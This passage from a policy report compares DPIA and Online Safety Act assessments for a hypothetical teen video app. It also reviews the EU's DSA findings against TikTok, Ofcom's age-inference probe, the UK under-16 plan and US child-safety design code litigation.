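A company can use the same measurements in several assessments, but it has to draw a separate conclusion for each. For the example app, two of them might compare like this:

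| Evidence | What the DPIA must settle | What the Online Safety Act assessment must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers see 18,000 harmful videos a day on the full-history feed and 8,000 without profiling | Whether the benefits of profiling justify 10,000 more harmful videos | How serious the risk from all 18,000 is, and how to reduce it |
| The age model treats 20,000 of the 200,000 teenagers as adults | Whether the model is accurate and fair enough to justify the data it uses | Whether the age check is effective enough to protect children |
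| Some teenagers watch after midnight | Whether personalisation adds to their lost sleep | Whether longer use exposes them to more harmful content |

If the company stopped profiling, it could lower the score for the first risk in its DPIA. Copying that score into its Online Safety Act assessment would be a mistake, because teenagers would still see 8,000 harmful videos a day.

The definitions of harm also differ. A clip of an idealised body may contribute to low self-esteem, which the Children's Code lists as a harm, without falling into any of the Online Safety Act's categories of harmful content. Reviewers can watch each sampled clip once and record a separate answer for each law. They should also record which country the sample came from, since a German sample may not reflect what UK teenagers see. Reusing the underlying viewing records is itself processing, so the DPIA should cover it.

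### The European Commission and TikTok

The Commission opened its DSA case against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online. In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings on the app's design and its treatment of minors. Preliminary findings are formal accusations that the company can answer before the Commission decides.

The first set, on 6 February, concerned addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised feed. The Commission criticised TikTok's time-management tools and found that the company's risk assessment had disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often users open it. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the investigators used TikTok's risk reports, internal data and answers to questions, as well as published research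 and interviews with experts. They therefore checked TikTok's account of its feed against other evidence, which the ICO has not yet done in any published decision on a recommender system.

TikTok told Gizmodo that the Commission's findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of the platform and that it would challenge them by every available means (*EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*). In Crowell & Moring's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*, the lawyer Edward Taelman says the Commission is effectively telling TikTok to design a less attractive app. That seems a fair description of the changes the Commission wants, but it is not a response to the narrower complaint that TikTok left night-time use out of its risk assessment.

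The second set, on 24 July, concerned public accounts. *EU charges TikTok with failing to protect children’s privacy under the DSA* (2026) reports that users aged 13 to 15 could easily switch from a private account to a public one. The feed could also recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds with public accounts to any other user, according to *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. A DPIA for a feed therefore has to cover the teenagers who appear in the videos as well as those who watch them.

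The third set is the most useful for anyone assessing a recommender system. On 6 November the Commission accused TikTok of failing to assess or reduce the "rabbit hole effect", in which users who engage with videos about subjects such as sadness or body image receive more and more of them (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). According to *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026), the Commission found that TikTok's measures to diversify recommendations did too little, that pressing "not interested" might not change the feed enough, and that the system gave viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test the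 algorithm regularly.

The example app's ranking formula has the same weakness. Clip A beat clip B earlier by 4.65 points to 2.60, mainly because of viewing time. Suppose the teenager taps "not interested" on similar clips, and the predicted probability that she will do so for A rises from 2% to 10%. The penalty grows from 0.4 points to 2, but A still wins by 3.05 to 2.60. B would overtake it only if the probability passed about 12%. Removing viewing time from the formula, as the Commission wants TikTok to do, would put B first even if she never tapped "not interested".

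TikTok also disputes the November findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). TikTok can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults a board of national regulators. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission does not appear to have issued such a decision as of early December 2026.

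### Ofcom and age inference

Ofcom opened its own investigation into TikTok on 16 July 2026 to examine whether the company protects children from harmful content as the Online Safety Act requires, and in particular how it checks ages. TikTok estimates users' ages partly from their behaviour, a method called age inference. In *TikTok’s child safety measures* (2026), Ofcom's director for strategy and research, Kate Davies, says of this method, "It is not in our guidance as an effective method of age check."

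La Télé's *Londres ouvre une enquête sur TikTok pour protection des enfants* (2026) reports that Ofcom told all social media companies that use age inference models for their child protection duties to switch to other methods without delay or produce reliable, convincing evidence that the models are highly effective. TikTok replied that it was confident it met its obligations and would work with Ofcom to demonstrate this. It also described its age inference as advanced and in line with that of its major competitors, though that comparison would not help much if Ofcom doubts the method used across the industry.

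The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom can also ask a court to block a service in the UK, a power the ICO lacks. No outcome of the TikTok investigation appears to have been published by early December.

The ICO accepts such estimates under certain conditions, so a company's age model could satisfy the ICO but fall short of Ofcom's standard. The two regulators issued a joint statement on age checks in March 2026, but a company still has to meet both sets of requirements. For the example app, both regulators would need the age model's error rates, overall and by group.

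### The planned UK ban for under-16s

The UK government's plan to stop social media platforms from serving under-16s would narrow the age range a DPIA covers, but platforms would still need a child-focused DPIA for their 16- and 17-year-old users because the Children's Code protects everyone under 18. Until the ban takes effect, the DPIA also has to cover every younger age group that uses the service.

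Some younger children will get past the age checks. Suppose 120,000 of the example app's 200,000 teenagers are under 16, and the checks keep out 95% of them. The other 6,000 would stay, probably with the settings for 16- and 17-year-olds or adults, and the company would have less reason to look for signs that they were struggling. After the Reddit fine, the company could not safely leave these children out of its DPIA just because its terms excluded them.

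The age checks would affect many more people, because the app might have to check all one million users, including 800,000 adults. The DPIA would have to explain what data the checks use and how long the company keeps that data. If the checks wrongly turned away 5% of the 80,000 older teenagers, 4,000 people would lose a service they were entitled to use. The company would also have to decide what to do with the viewing histories of the children it removed, and with any model it had trained on those histories. Services outside the ban would still need DPIAs covering younger children. The final rules will determine which services those are, so a company that offers both a video feed and a messaging app should assess them separately.

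### American laws and the First Amendment

The United States has no national equivalent of Article 35, but some states require assessments of services that children use. Connecticut and Colorado, for example, require them for services whose use of minors' data creates a heightened risk of harm. California went further in its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2022. The Act required companies to write a DPIA covering eight factors, and a timed plan to reduce the risks they found, before launching a service that children were likely to access. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, sued before the Act took effect, and a federal court blocked it in 2023.

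The main dispute over the DPIA was whether California was regulating data or speech. The state argued that the duty concerned companies' data practices, that it did not force them to express any message, and that the reports would stay confidential. NetChoice replied that the duty amounted to censorship because companies would have to tell the government which content might harm children and then restrict it.

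The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, largely agreed with NetChoice in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024). It held that the DPIA duty probably violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Most of the eight factors concerned exposure to harmful content, contact or conduct. The judges used California's own example of a pupil who researches eating disorders for school and then receives more content about them. To assess that risk, they reasoned, a company would have to decide which of that content is harmful, so the state would be compelling it to give an opinion on a controversial subject.

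Because the law compelled opinions and made companies act as censors, the court applied strict scrutiny, its most demanding test. California had to show that it chose the least restrictive way to protect children. The judges thought the state could have encouraged voluntary filters, taught families to use them and enforced existing criminal laws. These are imperfect substitutes, since a filter helps only families who use it and cannot change a platform's ranking weights. But the judges also suggested a disclosure law that defined data practices and product designs without referring to harmful content.

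That suggestion could affect how a legislature writes a new DPIA law. The example app's ranking weights and the number of viewing records it keeps are facts about its system, but its rate of harmful videos depends on what the company considers harmful. In a footnote, the court left open whether a narrower DPIA duty would survive if it covered only the processing of sensitive data about children and features that prolong use. A DPIA under that duty could still describe a feed in detail, but it would omit much of the evidence needed to judge proportionality.

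The Ninth Circuit ruled on the Act again on 12 March 2026. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), it lifted the block on the Act as a whole and on its age-estimation rule, because NetChoice had not shown how the law would apply across the full range of businesses it covers. It kept the block on the limits on using children's data and on manipulative design. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) explains that the court found terms such as "materially detrimental" and "best interests of children" too vague. California had argued that family courts already use "best interests of children", but those courts decide about one child at a time, while a platform has to decide in advance about millions. UK companies face the same difficulty under the first standard of the Children's Code, although the ICO has published guidance on how to apply it.

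The 2026 ruling took effect on 3 April, so many of the Act's other provisions now apply (Pozza, Stewart and colleagues, 2026, *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated*). The DPIA duty remains blocked while the case continues. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026), Johnson, who filed a brief defending the Act for the campaign group Common Sense Media, calls the court's recent decisions an important shift.

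California has had more success restricting feeds directly, though for now it cannot make companies document the content risks their feeds create. Another state law, SB 976, bars platforms from giving minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent. The appeals court largely upheld it in September 2025. In August 2026 a judge refused to block it, reasoning that a personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not protected speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

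Other states have taken different approaches:

| State law | Does it require a DPIA? | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | Yes, but courts have blocked the duty | Many other provisions in effect since April 2026; case continues |
| Maryland Kids Code | Yes, for each covered product, by 1 April 2026 | In force; NetChoice's challenge continues |
| Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | Apparently not | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
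| South Carolina's 2026 law | No | In force since February 2026; no court had blocked it by June |

Maryland's law is the most important test of whether an American state can require a DPIA for children's services. It requires companies to act in children's best interests (Perkins Coie, *NetChoice Challenge to Maryland Kids Code Moves Forward*). The Ninth Circuit found that phrase, among others, too vague in California's law, but the California rulings do not bind the Maryland court, which is in a different federal circuit. Maryland argues that it is regulating how companies treat young consumers, not what they publish. In November 2025 Judge Richard Bennett let NetChoice's free speech claims proceed but left the law in force (Bloomberg Law, *NetChoice Advances Free Speech Challenge to Maryland ‘Kids Code’*, 2025). In July 2026 he allowed NetChoice to add a claim that the law burdens trade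 between states, but did not decide whether the law is constitutional (MLex, *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge*, 2026). Because the law is still in force, the companies it covers should already have completed their DPIAs.

Vermont relies more on disclosure. Fox Rothschild's *The Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2025) describes extensive transparency duties, including information about algorithms and how long a company keeps data for each feature. A company with a stage-by-stage inventory of its feed would already have most of the facts it needs for these disclosures. Gravel & Shea's *Vermont Attorney General’s Office Seeks Public Comments on Age-Appropriate Design Code Rules* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general was seeking comments on draft rules in September 2026. According to *Vermont* (2026), nobody had challenged the Act in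 court by mid-July 2026.
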